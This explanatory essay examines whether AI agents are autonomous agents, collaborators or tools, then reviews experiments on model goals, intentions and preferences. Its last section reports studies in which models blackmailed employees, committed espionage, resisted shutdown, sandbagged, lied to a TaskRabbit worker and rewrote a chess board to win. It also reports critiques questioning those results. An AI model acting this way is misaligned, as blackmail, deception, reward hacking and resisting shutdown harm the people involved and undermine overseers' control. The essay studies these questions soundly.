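A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this, since it only starts a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has more. It cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust is comparable. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep their limits in mind. Both differ from a grain of sand in a current, even when the grain happens to follow the same path.

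Today's AI agents score higher on several of these capacities. They have goals that guide their decisions, and they form and evaluate plans. But people mostly specify those goals, and the systems are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. Chai and Railton regard this as a fact about current technology, not about agency as such. Animals and people benefit from revising their final goals as well as their plans. Built-in responses require few resources and work well in familiar conditions, but an agent that relies on them adapts poorly when conditions change. Chai and Railton disagree with Popa in treating the dependence on human goals as something that later systems could lose.

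The game-playing program AlphaZero illustrates why the capacities need separate treatment. Its developers found that it played chess and Go better as they removed human input, and it learned by playing against itself until it made moves that no person had taught it. It became much more independent in learning and in choosing means, but its goal, like AlphaGo's, was still the one its developers had given it.

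Ranisch and Salloch describe another graded account, the philosopher Leonard Dung's "agency profile", which also treats autonomy as only one of several components of agency. The others include goal-directedness, efficacy, planning and the ability to act for reasons.

A profile does not set a threshold for any capacity, which is inconvenient for a court or regulator that needs a yes or no. *Agency is not a natural kind*, another LessWrong post, suggests that we should not expect more than a profile. It follows Derek Parfit, who argued that questions about personal identity are questions about other facts, such as psychological connections between a person now and a person later. Similarly, once we know what a system can represent, plan and learn, there may be no further fact about whether it is *really* an agent. This argument is persuasive for the sponge larva but less so for endorsement,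 which does not seem to be just more planning or learning. Chai and Railton allow for endorsement by listing self-reflection and self-regulation in light of norms among the additional capacities of more sophisticated agents. All these profiles also assume that a system can be described by itself, which Timaite and Castelle contest in *Agents Without Agency*.

### Which sense of autonomy each argument reaches

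The arguments for requiring goals of one's own are strong when they concern autonomy of ends. Even there, it is better to require that an agent endorse its goals than that it originate them, because requiring self-originated goals excludes too many people. Popa and Fernández-Macías do not deny that agents can work unattended or choose their own methods. The behavioural arguments establish these practical kinds of autonomy, but they do not show that an agent's final goals are its own.

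| Argument | What it requires of an agent | Sense of autonomy it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory of action | Desires and beliefs that cause its behaviour in the right way | Means, if choosing a method requires a reason; otherwise none |
| Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires | Endorsement of the desires on which it acts | Ends |
| Popa and the subgoal argument | Final goals that do not derive from human purposes | Ends |
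| Refusal test in Social Europe | The ability to turn down a task because of its own values | Ends |
| Floridi and Sanders's definition | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability at a chosen level | Operation |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Behaviour that is easiest to predict by attributing goals | Means; bears on ends if a goal persists when instructions change |
| Profile of Chai and Railton | Several capacities, each in some degree | All three, as separate questions |

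## Philosophical arguments: collaboration, delegation or tool use?

Neves's description of Moltbook as human-AI collaboration is a stronger claim than it seems. Nobody doubts that people set the agents up, but collaborating requires more than contributing to the same result. Two strangers who happen to walk down a street at the same pace are not walking together, even if they look exactly like two friends who are. Whether a person and an AI agent can do something together depends on what distinguishes the friends from the strangers.

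### Shared intention

Most philosophers answer that the friends share an intention. The best-known account of what this involves is that of Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, who set it out in the early 1990s. Suppose that Ruth and Omar are neighbours with a broken fence between their gardens. On Bratman's account, they have a shared intention to repair it if three conditions hold:

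1. Ruth intends that they repair the fence, and Omar intends that they repair the fence.
2. Each intends that they do this because of both of those intentions, in accordance with them, and through subplans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge: both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

Subplans mesh when the job can be done in a way that carries out all of them. If Ruth plans to use only wooden posts and Omar only steel ones, their subplans do not mesh, though they can negotiate. The second condition also excludes force. In one of Bratman's examples, a gangster intends that he and another man go to New York, and plans to take the other man there in the boot of a car. Even if the other man plans to do the same to him, they do not share an intention to go.

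An AI agent without intentions fails the first condition for collaboration, and therefore the other two, since both refer to the intentions in the first. So the argument that AI agents are not autonomous because they have no intentions conflicts with the argument that they are not autonomous because their activity is really collaboration.

Bratman presents his conditions as sufficient but not necessary for a shared intention, so there could be other ways to share one. But his account is among the less demanding. Bratman (2022) argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that the capacity to plan one's own activities over time, with some further elements, is enough for acting together. Margaret Gilbert, by contrast, requires participants to make commitments that oblige them to one another, which would exclude anything that cannot have obligations. John Searle requires each participant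 to have a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Searle holds that we-intentions distinguish a shared activity from a collection of individual acts. He also regards them as a biological phenomenon, so no computer program could have one.

The encyclopedia also describes work influenced by Anscombe and Wittgenstein that understands intention in terms of intentional action, not as an inner attitude. On this view, an AI agent might collaborate without having any particular mental state, but it would then be acting intentionally, so it would have intentions.

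The conflict is a problem only for people who make both arguments. Neves reportedly argued from the human contribution, and Spider's Web added the point about missing desires and goals. Someone who wants to keep both arguments could call the agents tools instead of collaborators, or require less for something to count as collaboration.

### The case for calling agents tools

In *AI is not an agent*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) compares descriptions of AI as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool, and rejects the word "collaboration". She argues that calling AI a collaborator assumes that people and machines both have agency, which puts persons and artefacts on the same level. In her view, collaboration requires parties of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility, and current AI systems do not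 qualify. An agent, in her account, acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct. She concludes that AI is an advanced tool that should stay under human control and serve human purposes.

This position is consistent, but the demand for similar status is too strict. A grandmother and her four-year-old grandson can bake a cake together, even though only the grandmother would be to blame if they left the oven on. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson state the requirement more loosely in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), where the parties "are (or behave as if they are)" of similar status. Taken literally, the words in brackets would allow a machine that only behaves like a colleague to count as a collaborator. Evans, Robbins and Bryson are still wary of the collaboration metaphor, and suggest that respect for human dignity may require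 sharply distinguishing real peers from false ones.

Margaryan also treats "tool" and "agent" as alternatives, but one thing can be both. A shepherd uses a dog to move sheep, and the dog watches the flock, pursues a goal and picks its own path. AI systems that people use as instruments may likewise be agents, and may have autonomy of operation or of means. Margaryan recommends that a person be at the helm, but an agent can operate without anyone there, as when it answers email at three in the morning.

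A less drastic option is to keep the word "agency" but distinguish three kinds. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, published in April 2026, uses "artificial agency" for behaviour that appears goal-directed but derives from programmed or trained objectives. This becomes "delegated agency" when people authorise and constrain it for a specific purpose. The third kind, moral agency, requires an understanding of norms and the capacity to be held accountable. The article concludes that responsibility lies with the people who delegate and design. Margaryan would presumably welcome that conclusion, and one can accept it without denying that AI agents are agents.

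### Supervised collaboration

The philosopher Sven Nyholm uses the word "collaboration" in a less demanding sense. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, which discusses self-driving cars and military robots, Nyholm (2017) analyses agency by the functions a system can perform, leaving aside which of its actions are intentional. The simplest agent he describes is a robot that looks around a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules as it pursues its goal, and a still more advanced one does so under a supervisor who can stop it or take over. Responsible agents can also understand criticism of what they do and either defend their conduct or change it. A self-driving car obeys traffic rules and defers to its passenger or its makers, but it cannot discuss its reasons, so Nyholm counts it as a supervised agent but not a responsible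 one.

Nyholm uses two examples of a small child to distinguish acting alone from collaborating. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting alone, because the game was her idea. Another child rakes leaves because a parent told her to, while the parent checks that she does it properly. She is collaborating with the parent, even if she does most of the work, because the goal came from the parent. A self-driving car does not choose its destination, so by this standard it drives in collaboration with people.

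Nyholm draws a conclusion about responsibility from another example. An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, and the child carries the gun and does most of the work. We hold the adult responsible, because the adult started the robbery and is supervising it. Nyholm thinks the same reasoning applies to robots, which leaves much less room than other philosophers fear for a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The harder problem is to determine *which* people are responsible. He suggests asking:

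- who is supervising the system;
- who can start it, take over from it or stop it;
- whose preferences its behaviour follows;
- who is best placed to observe it;
- who understands, at least in outline, how it works.

Ownership and people's roles matter too. When a car's maker keeps monitoring and updating it, Nyholm says, the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means. That division fits the inbox agent less well. The maintainer set the end, but neither he nor the model's developer chose to pursue it by writing to a stranger about her tutorial. The maintainer was best placed to stop the letter, the developer knows most about how the model works, and nobody was watching the agent that night.

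One objection to Nyholm's standard for collaboration is that supervision and an assigned goal are not enough for doing something *together*. A passenger may intend to use the car to get home without intending that she and the car drive there. Similarly, the maintainer wants a clear inbox and uses the agent to get one. So Bratman's first condition can fail on the human side too.

Bratman's account was also not designed for hierarchies. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) discusses small-scale cases without unequal authority, such as two people singing a duet, and excludes an orchestra with a conductor. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro later extended the account to groups in which some people give orders. Subordinates in such a group intend to make the orders part of their own plans, but the group still needs a shared intention. What Nyholm calls collaboration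 is therefore closer to supervised service.

Nyholm's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on whether we call the relationship collaboration, however. He points out that someone who chooses to use dangerous equipment run by a randomising algorithm can be responsible for the harm it does, even though she could neither predict nor control it. The handler of a police dog must make sure that the dog is properly trained and keep it away from bystanders, whether or not she and the dog are, strictly speaking, collaborating.

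### Composite agents and co-agency

Van Lier rejects Floridi's description of language models as "intelligence-free agents" and adapts Nyholm's idea. She argues that ChatGPT produces no text without a prompt, and no meaningful text without a user who knows what to ask, checks the result and corrects it. The user and the model therefore produce the text together. Van Lier describes them as a single collaborative agent made up of a human and a non-autonomous language model, whereas Nyholm describes two agents, one under the other's authority.

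This removes the conflict, because the person can supply all the intentions and the model no longer has to share one with anybody. But it also makes the model part of a collaborator rather than a collaborator itself, and only for as long as a person supervises the work.

Van Lier wrote in 2023 about chatbots that wait for a message. A timer can now start an AI agent, so the observation that a model does nothing unprompted is less persuasive. The operator's standing instructions are still a kind of prompt, but an operator who wrote them months ago and has not looked since is not checking and correcting the agent's output.

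Van Lier leaves open whether a language model could be an agent by itself. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Steward, she holds that something is an agent if things can be "up to" it. An animal has to eat, for instance, but it settles when to eat and where to look for food. Following Edmund Husserl, she adds that an agent behaves in stable patterns but can always depart from them. She asks whether a language model can settle anything without a prompt, or decline to respond. She is also undecided whether self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses and then designs and runs the experiments to test them, are autonomous or just highly automated. Steward's minimum requirement for agency, settling *how* one does things, is close to autonomy of means, so an agent could meet it while pursuing an assigned goal.

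Relational accounts go further and locate agency in the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions. The author of one such account, published in the journal AI and Ethics and summarised in the author's *Behind the Paper* post, thinks that "tool" and "autonomous actor" are both incomplete descriptions of systems that work under delegation and supervision. The author proposes describing human-AI "co-agency" along four dimensions: initiative (where delegation begins), decision scope (how far it extends), oversight (how people keep supervising) and responsibility attribution (who remains accountable). The author worries most that human accountability can erode while people are still present, because their roles are unclear.

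Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, apply a similar approach to automated healthcare. They write that a robot cannot act autonomously because it acts only together with the people who deploy and maintain it, and that those people also depend on the robot and its infrastructure. The dependence is real, but it is a weak reason to deny that the robot is autonomous. A surgeon can't operate without electricity, sterile instruments and an anaesthetist, and we do not conclude that she lacks autonomy. If dependence on others were enough for co-agency, everything anyone did would be co-agency, and the word would not distinguish Moltbook from a site where people post by hand. The four dimensions are more useful because arrangements differ on them. For example, an agent that may only draft replies has a narrower decision scope than one that may send them.

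### Who retains authority?

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, classifies agents by whether they act under a *mandate*, not by whether they collaborate. A mandate is a record that a person or organisation, the principal, creates by authorising the agent to act on their behalf, and that the principal can revoke. An agent is delegated while a mandate is in force and autonomous otherwise.

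The test applies only to systems that qualify as agents. They must perceive their situation, have standing intentions, assess what matters in the situation, select behaviour within constraints and revise it in response to feedback. Ferreira defines all of these by their role in organising behaviour, without claiming that the system has any experience. A thermostat does not meet these requirements, but its temperature setting is a very simple mandate, so he calls the thermostat a delegated system but not a delegated agent.

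Where an agent's goals come from does not affect whether it is autonomous. A person can give an agent all its goals, and the agent is still autonomous if that person then surrenders all authority over how it pursues them. A driverless car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip acts by delegation, however well it drives, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale reverses this order, placing a Waymo car above AlphaGo, because it measures what a system can do without oversight.

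Ferreira also separates the mandate from ownership. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, but need not be the principal. For example, a software company might run an agent while a customer holds the mandate. The principal is accountable for the agent's behaviour while a mandate is in force, and the current owner is accountable otherwise. An agent that passes work to another can give it the same authority or less, but never more.

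On this account, an agent can take the initiative without being autonomous. Ferreira distinguishes a timer that triggers a fixed action from one that wakes an agent to assess whether anything needs doing. In the second case, he calls the agent's behaviour *proactive* if its own assessment led to it and no current instruction called for it. If OpenClaw's heartbeat works this way, an agent that posts on Moltbook unasked is both proactive and delegated.

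Ferreira's autonomy depends on the agent's standing in relation to other parties, much as being self-employed depends on whom one works for, not how well one works. It is therefore distinct from autonomy of operation, of means or of ends. This makes the test useful for assigning responsibility, but it gives odd results when the question is what an agent might do. Ferreira treats an agent that exceeds its authority as still delegated and counts its conduct as a violation. If the principal then revokes the mandate but cannot switch the agent off, the agent becomes autonomous at that moment, even though its software has not changed.

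### An agent its operator has forgotten

The accounts diverge when people stop thinking about the agent. Suppose the maintainer loses interest in his software project in March. He never cancels the instruction to keep the inbox clear, the computer stays on in a cupboard, and his bank card is still charged for the language model. All summer, the agent answers email and occasionally writes to strangers about their tutorials. The maintainer could stop it in a minute but does not think to. In September he dies, and his sister inherits the computer without knowing that the agent exists.

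The table applies each account to the two stages of the story.

| Account | March to September: the maintainer could stop the agent but has forgotten it | After September: his sister owns the computer and does not know about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | No shared intention, so his account gives no ground for calling it collaboration | The same |
| Margaryan | A tool that nobody is using | The same |
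| Nyholm | Doubtful: the goal is the maintainer's and he could intervene, but he is not supervising | No collaboration; ownership points to the sister |
| van Lier | No supervising human part, so no collaborative agent; whether the model and its software are an agent is open | The same |
| Co-agency in AI and Ethics | Much initiative, wide decision scope, no oversight, unclear responsibility | The same, with responsibility still less clear |
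| Ferreira | Delegated; the maintainer answers for it | Autonomous, if nobody has taken over the mandate; the sister answers for it |

From March to September, the verdict depends largely on whether the power to intervene counts when nobody uses it. Ferreira holds that it does, because a mandate stays in force until it expires or the principal revokes it. Van Lier's collaborative agent needs a person who is actually guiding the work. Nyholm defines supervised agency as having an authority who watches the agent and can stop it. He did not have to choose between these conditions because the drivers and commanding officers in his examples meet both. He accepts that people might one day lose control of robots altogether, and that those robots could not be seen as collaborating with anyone. A forgotten agent falls between that case and his normal ones, because its maintainer can still control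 it but no longer does.

Only on Ferreira's account does the agent become autonomous, and it does so because of a death it cannot notice. He also makes the sister answerable for something she has never heard of. It would be harsh to blame her for a letter the agent sent in October, but it is easy to argue that she has a duty to switch the agent off once she discovers it. The tool account has a different problem, because Margaryan describes a person who uses AI for her own purposes, and nobody is doing that from March onwards. Even so, we can fault the maintainer for leaving the agent on, just as we could fault him for leaving a garden sprinkler running and flooding the neighbours.

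The agent does the same things whichever account is correct. The accounts disagree about how the agent relates to the people around it, and therefore about who should be held responsible for what it does.

Choosing a model and a personality for a Moltbook agent is closer to writing a job description than to sharing the work. Collaboration requires continued participation, so a person who only set up the agent is not collaborating with it months later.

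### Collaboration as a design aim

People also use "collaboration" to describe what they would like AI systems to make possible, rather than how existing systems work. Margaryan reports that the American computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, in his 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis", envisaged people setting the goals, framing the hypotheses and judging the results while computers did the routine work. Ferreira traces his ideal of a personal assistant to Licklider. The assistant would work under a standing mandate, stay closely attuned to its user's situation, and support the user's judgement without replacing it.

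Unger and Narayanan (2026), an economist and a computer scientist, make collaboration between people and AI agents the aim of a research programme. They contrast it with delegation, in which a person gives an agent a task and comes back later to check the result. They argue that a human "in the loop" in this way is involved only at the start and the end. In a collaboration, the person would keep steering the agent throughout its work.

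This requires, among other things, what Unger and Narayanan call "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can intervene in the middle of a task. To build them, developers would need records of how people do each kind of work, as well as of the finished product. Such records are plentiful for programming, because public code repositories preserve the steps by which programs developed, but scarce for law and medicine. Unger and Narayanan think that if open-source software had never existed, and coding agents had learned to produce finished programs with no readable source code, those agents would replace programmers instead of making them more capable.

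An agent's speed also affects whether we collaborate with it or delegate to it. If a colleague left the room for twenty minutes to think about every question, we would at best be delegating to him, not having a conversation. Unger and Narayanan report that many programmers who have moved from writing code to supervising agents complain of lost concentration, overload and burnout. They hypothesize that faster agents designed for continual steering could reverse this.

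These proposals concern what the person can see and do while the agent is running, so someone can consistently hold that AI agents have no intentions and that engineers should aim to build them for collaboration. But that aim does not show that existing agents are collaborators. By Unger and Narayanan's standard, using an OpenClaw agent that starts on a timer and posts while its owner is asleep is clearly delegation.

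Better design would not make an agent a partner who can share the blame. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, published in May 2026, compared how people interact with artificial agents and with other people. When the agents had human-equivalent roles and performed as well as humans, behavioural measures of trust and task results were comparable to those with human partners. But people attributed less responsibility to the agents, and according to the review, people who work with them may end up bearing too much of it.

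## Experiments on models: do they have goals and intentions?

A log cannot show why an agent acted, so some researchers change something, such as the outcome, the instructions or the role the model plays, and observe whether its behaviour changes. Others look for goals inside the network. Such experiments can show that an outcome guides what a model does, but it is harder to show whose goal it is.

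### A definition of intention that researchers can test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention *with which* an agent acts as the outcomes that give it a reason for its choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it if guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

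Suppose the inbox agent can either write to the stranger about her faulty tutorial or do nothing. Utility measures how good a result is for the agent. A corrected tutorial adds 10 units of utility, and writing the letter subtracts 1. The letter would get the tutorial corrected. It would also startle the stranger, but that doesn't affect the agent's utility.

- As things stand, writing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and leaving the matter alone is worth 0, so the agent writes.
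- If the correction were guaranteed, leaving the matter alone would be worth 10, which is at least as good as 9. The agent therefore intends the correction.
- If only her surprise were guaranteed, leaving the matter alone would still be worth 0. The agent therefore does not intend to startle her.

The formal definition compares policies, which are rules for selecting actions. An agent following policy π intentionally causes outcomes O in a particular situation if there is an alternative policy π′, a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and a set of situations W that includes the present one, such that

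E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W to what π would have produced]

Here E[U] is the agent's expected utility, and no smaller Y or W may satisfy the inequality. Requiring Y to be as small as possible excludes side effects. If both the correction and the surprise were guaranteed, leaving the matter alone would be worth 10, but guaranteeing the correction alone is enough.

Y can contain several outcomes because an agent can have several reasons for acting. Suppose the correction were worth 6, a friendly reply were worth 5, and writing the letter still subtracted 1, so that writing would be worth 10. Inaction would be worth 6 if the correction alone were guaranteed, 5 if the reply alone were guaranteed, and 11 if both were. Only guaranteeing both would make inaction worth at least as much as writing, so the agent would intend both. Intention also depends on the situation. If the woman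 was going to correct the tutorial that night anyway, the agent did not intentionally cause the correction on that occasion.

This definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which researchers cannot directly observe in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the researcher fixes the outcome and observes whether the agent adopts a different policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally under every such change and departs from the alternative policy only for strictly higher utility. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best. The behavioural version is also so inclusive that it would count a thermostat as intending to warm the room, because the thermostat leaves the boiler off if the room is warm anyway.

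Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition of intention to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself, but when he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change meant that it had intended to get him medical attention. In another conversation, GPT-4's assigned goal was to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit if the user had mentioned an apple, but not if the user had already mentioned a banana. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation to monkeys first.

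In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence was meant to fix the outcome, since he would have the knowledge whatever GPT-4 did. Because it changed GPT-4's behaviour, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have identified the explosive until the user named it, which would make the teaching unintentional. They also suggest that the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. A prompt change meant to fix the outcome can therefore also alter what a model represents or which of its goals prevails.

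The same test can reveal a goal that nobody assigned. In the video game CoinRun, a coin normally lies at the far right of each level. Researchers trained an agent to collect the coin, but when they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It did so even when they placed the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did learn to collect them. Training gave the first agent a different goal from the one its developers intended, though nothing suggests that the agent endorsed it.

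### How strongly does a system pursue a goal?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume that it is pursuing a given goal. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knew nothing about its goals would give each direction a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumed that it wanted the cheese but made mistakes could predict 0.8 and 0.2. The measure is the average gain in the logarithm of the predicted probability:

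0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

The prediction of 0.8 comes from a general rule that makes the probability of each move proportional to e^(β × utility). Utility is +1 for the cheese and −1 for its absence, and β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The researcher picks the β that best predicts the behaviour, which here is ln 2. If the goal is unknown, a computer can also search through many possible utility functions.

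A mouse that always fled from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well. The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. By this measure, every deterministic system is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be of little use.

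One of their theorems concerns the difference between final goals and subgoals. If an agent can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the later outcome. For example, if correcting tutorials were the only way the inbox agent could reduce the mail, its behaviour would fit a desire for correct tutorials at least as well as a desire for a clear inbox. Watching it for longer would not distinguish the two desires. Someone would have to break the link between the tutorials and the inbox, for instance by cancelling the instruction about the inbox.

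A weak system that tries hard can look less goal-directed than a strong one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model with itself:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and a model's abilities would allow it to build one of 18 centimetres. If it builds one of 17 centimetres, it scores 2/3. A model with limited ability can still score 1 if it uses that ability fully.

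Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres high, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while random actions and Wikipedia excerpts interrupted it. The researchers ran each task 30 times per model. They also tested the component skills separately and used the results to simulate how well each model would have done if it had fully applied those skills.

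Most models fell short, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The length of the text they had to process did not explain the decline. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated a remark that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

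The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model. But Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring carefully. They ran the tests in March and April 2025, and newer models may well score higher, but a higher score would still be evidence that a model pursues a goal someone else gave it.

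### Do models have stable preferences?

We would expect a model with final goals of its own to favour some outcomes consistently, even without being told to. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, and found that more capable models made more coherent choices. However, the outcomes they choose never happen, so a model loses nothing by answering insincerely.

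*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 20 models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models could do a short or a long version of the same task, such as sorting words alphabetically or inventing metaphors. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and the gap tended to be wider in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred explaining concepts to recommending products.

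Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". The researchers created these by letting models write whatever they liked and then constructing questions that would elicit similar texts. They describe many of the models' preferences as emergent, because the training objectives do not readily explain them. For example, models avoid tedious tasks, which is surprising because developers often reward them for doing such tasks.

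These results are good evidence that models have preferences, by which Wang and colleagues mean only dispositions to choose. They are weaker evidence of goals, since a model may pick a "leisure" question because the answer resembles text it is likely to produce. If it had a goal, we would expect it to act to get the tasks it prefers. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

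In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test of coherence. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' study and wrote six variants of each, three worse than the original and three better. After they discarded unclear sets, 100 "ladders" of seven rungs remained. A model then chose between each rung and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair. It passed for a given ladder and comparison statement if it chose each rung at least as often as every worse rung.

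| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering improved all three models, but the largest was not the most coherent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge as models become more capable. But Wang and colleagues report that more capable models have fewer preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Both could be correct, since a model might rank a fixed set of options consistently and still respond erratically to a small improvement in one of them.

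Ajayi and colleagues' pass mark is strict because a single small dip over seven rungs counts as a failure, but a model that rejected all seven rungs every time would pass. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what share of a model's values is coherent, though they do show that earlier studies overestimated how well a model's choices predict what it will choose when the options change.

Time preferences raise a similar doubt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models showed extreme and inconsistent preferences for earlier rewards once researchers went beyond a standard questionnaire. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' judgements changed with the order of the options and the wording. People are inconsistent too, and we do not conclude that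 they have no goals. But it is hard to attribute a goal to anything whose preferences change whenever the options are reordered.

An intention, unlike a preference, has to last beyond a single choice. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes tests of goal drift in which a model manages a simulated share portfolio under a "green" mandate. The model can drift by buying shares that break the mandate, but more often it drifts by failing to act, for example by keeping polluting companies' shares after being told to return to a carbon-neutral portfolio. The survey links this to pattern-matching, in which the model treats the distractions and competing goals in its recent input as the new norm.

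*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two causes of drift. In "binding drift", the model's input still contains both the goal and the thing it concerns, but the model loses the connection between them. In "commitment drift", the intention is missing from later inputs. A language model that receives a fresh input at each step can keep to a plan only if the surrounding software includes the plan in that input. Any commitment then belongs to the agent as a whole and not to the model. This need not count against the agent, since forgetful people also rely on diaries, but someone else can change the agent's stored plan between steps.

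### Blackmail, shutdown and the ape-language comparison

The best-known experiments give a model a goal and then create an obstacle to achieving it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in fictional companies and varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's. In one scenario, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and could use this to blackmail him. According to passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to cause harm, including through blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, and wrote that it knew of no such case outside experiments.

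Varying the conflict is sensible because it helps distinguish a model that pursues its assigned goal from one that is just prone to misbehave. But a model that uses blackmail to achieve an assigned goal shows autonomy only in its choice of means. Even a model that resists being replaced may do so only because it cannot finish its task otherwise, which would make its survival a subgoal.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute doubt that such scenarios reveal much about what models are inclined to do. They note that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary materials that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore shows that models *can* produce blackmail, but reveals little about how often they would do so in a less contrived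 situation.

The paper's title refers to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was initially excited by this work and trained a chimpanzee called Nim. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated pleading for an orange. The researchers had collected striking anecdotes without considering other explanations, and funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

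Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want a system to have. In one often repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, models gave wrong answers after researchers had instructed them to, as we would expect of models that follow instructions. Other researchers reported that models hacked a chess game to beat a stronger opponent, but their definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.

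In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to switch them off before they had finished a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined one such result in 2025 and attributed it to ambiguous instructions, since the models they tested complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Summerfield and colleagues make the same point by imagining a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. It might recommend sometimes one and sometimes the other. Nobody would infer a drive for self-preservation from this behavior, although the shutdown experiment has the same structure.

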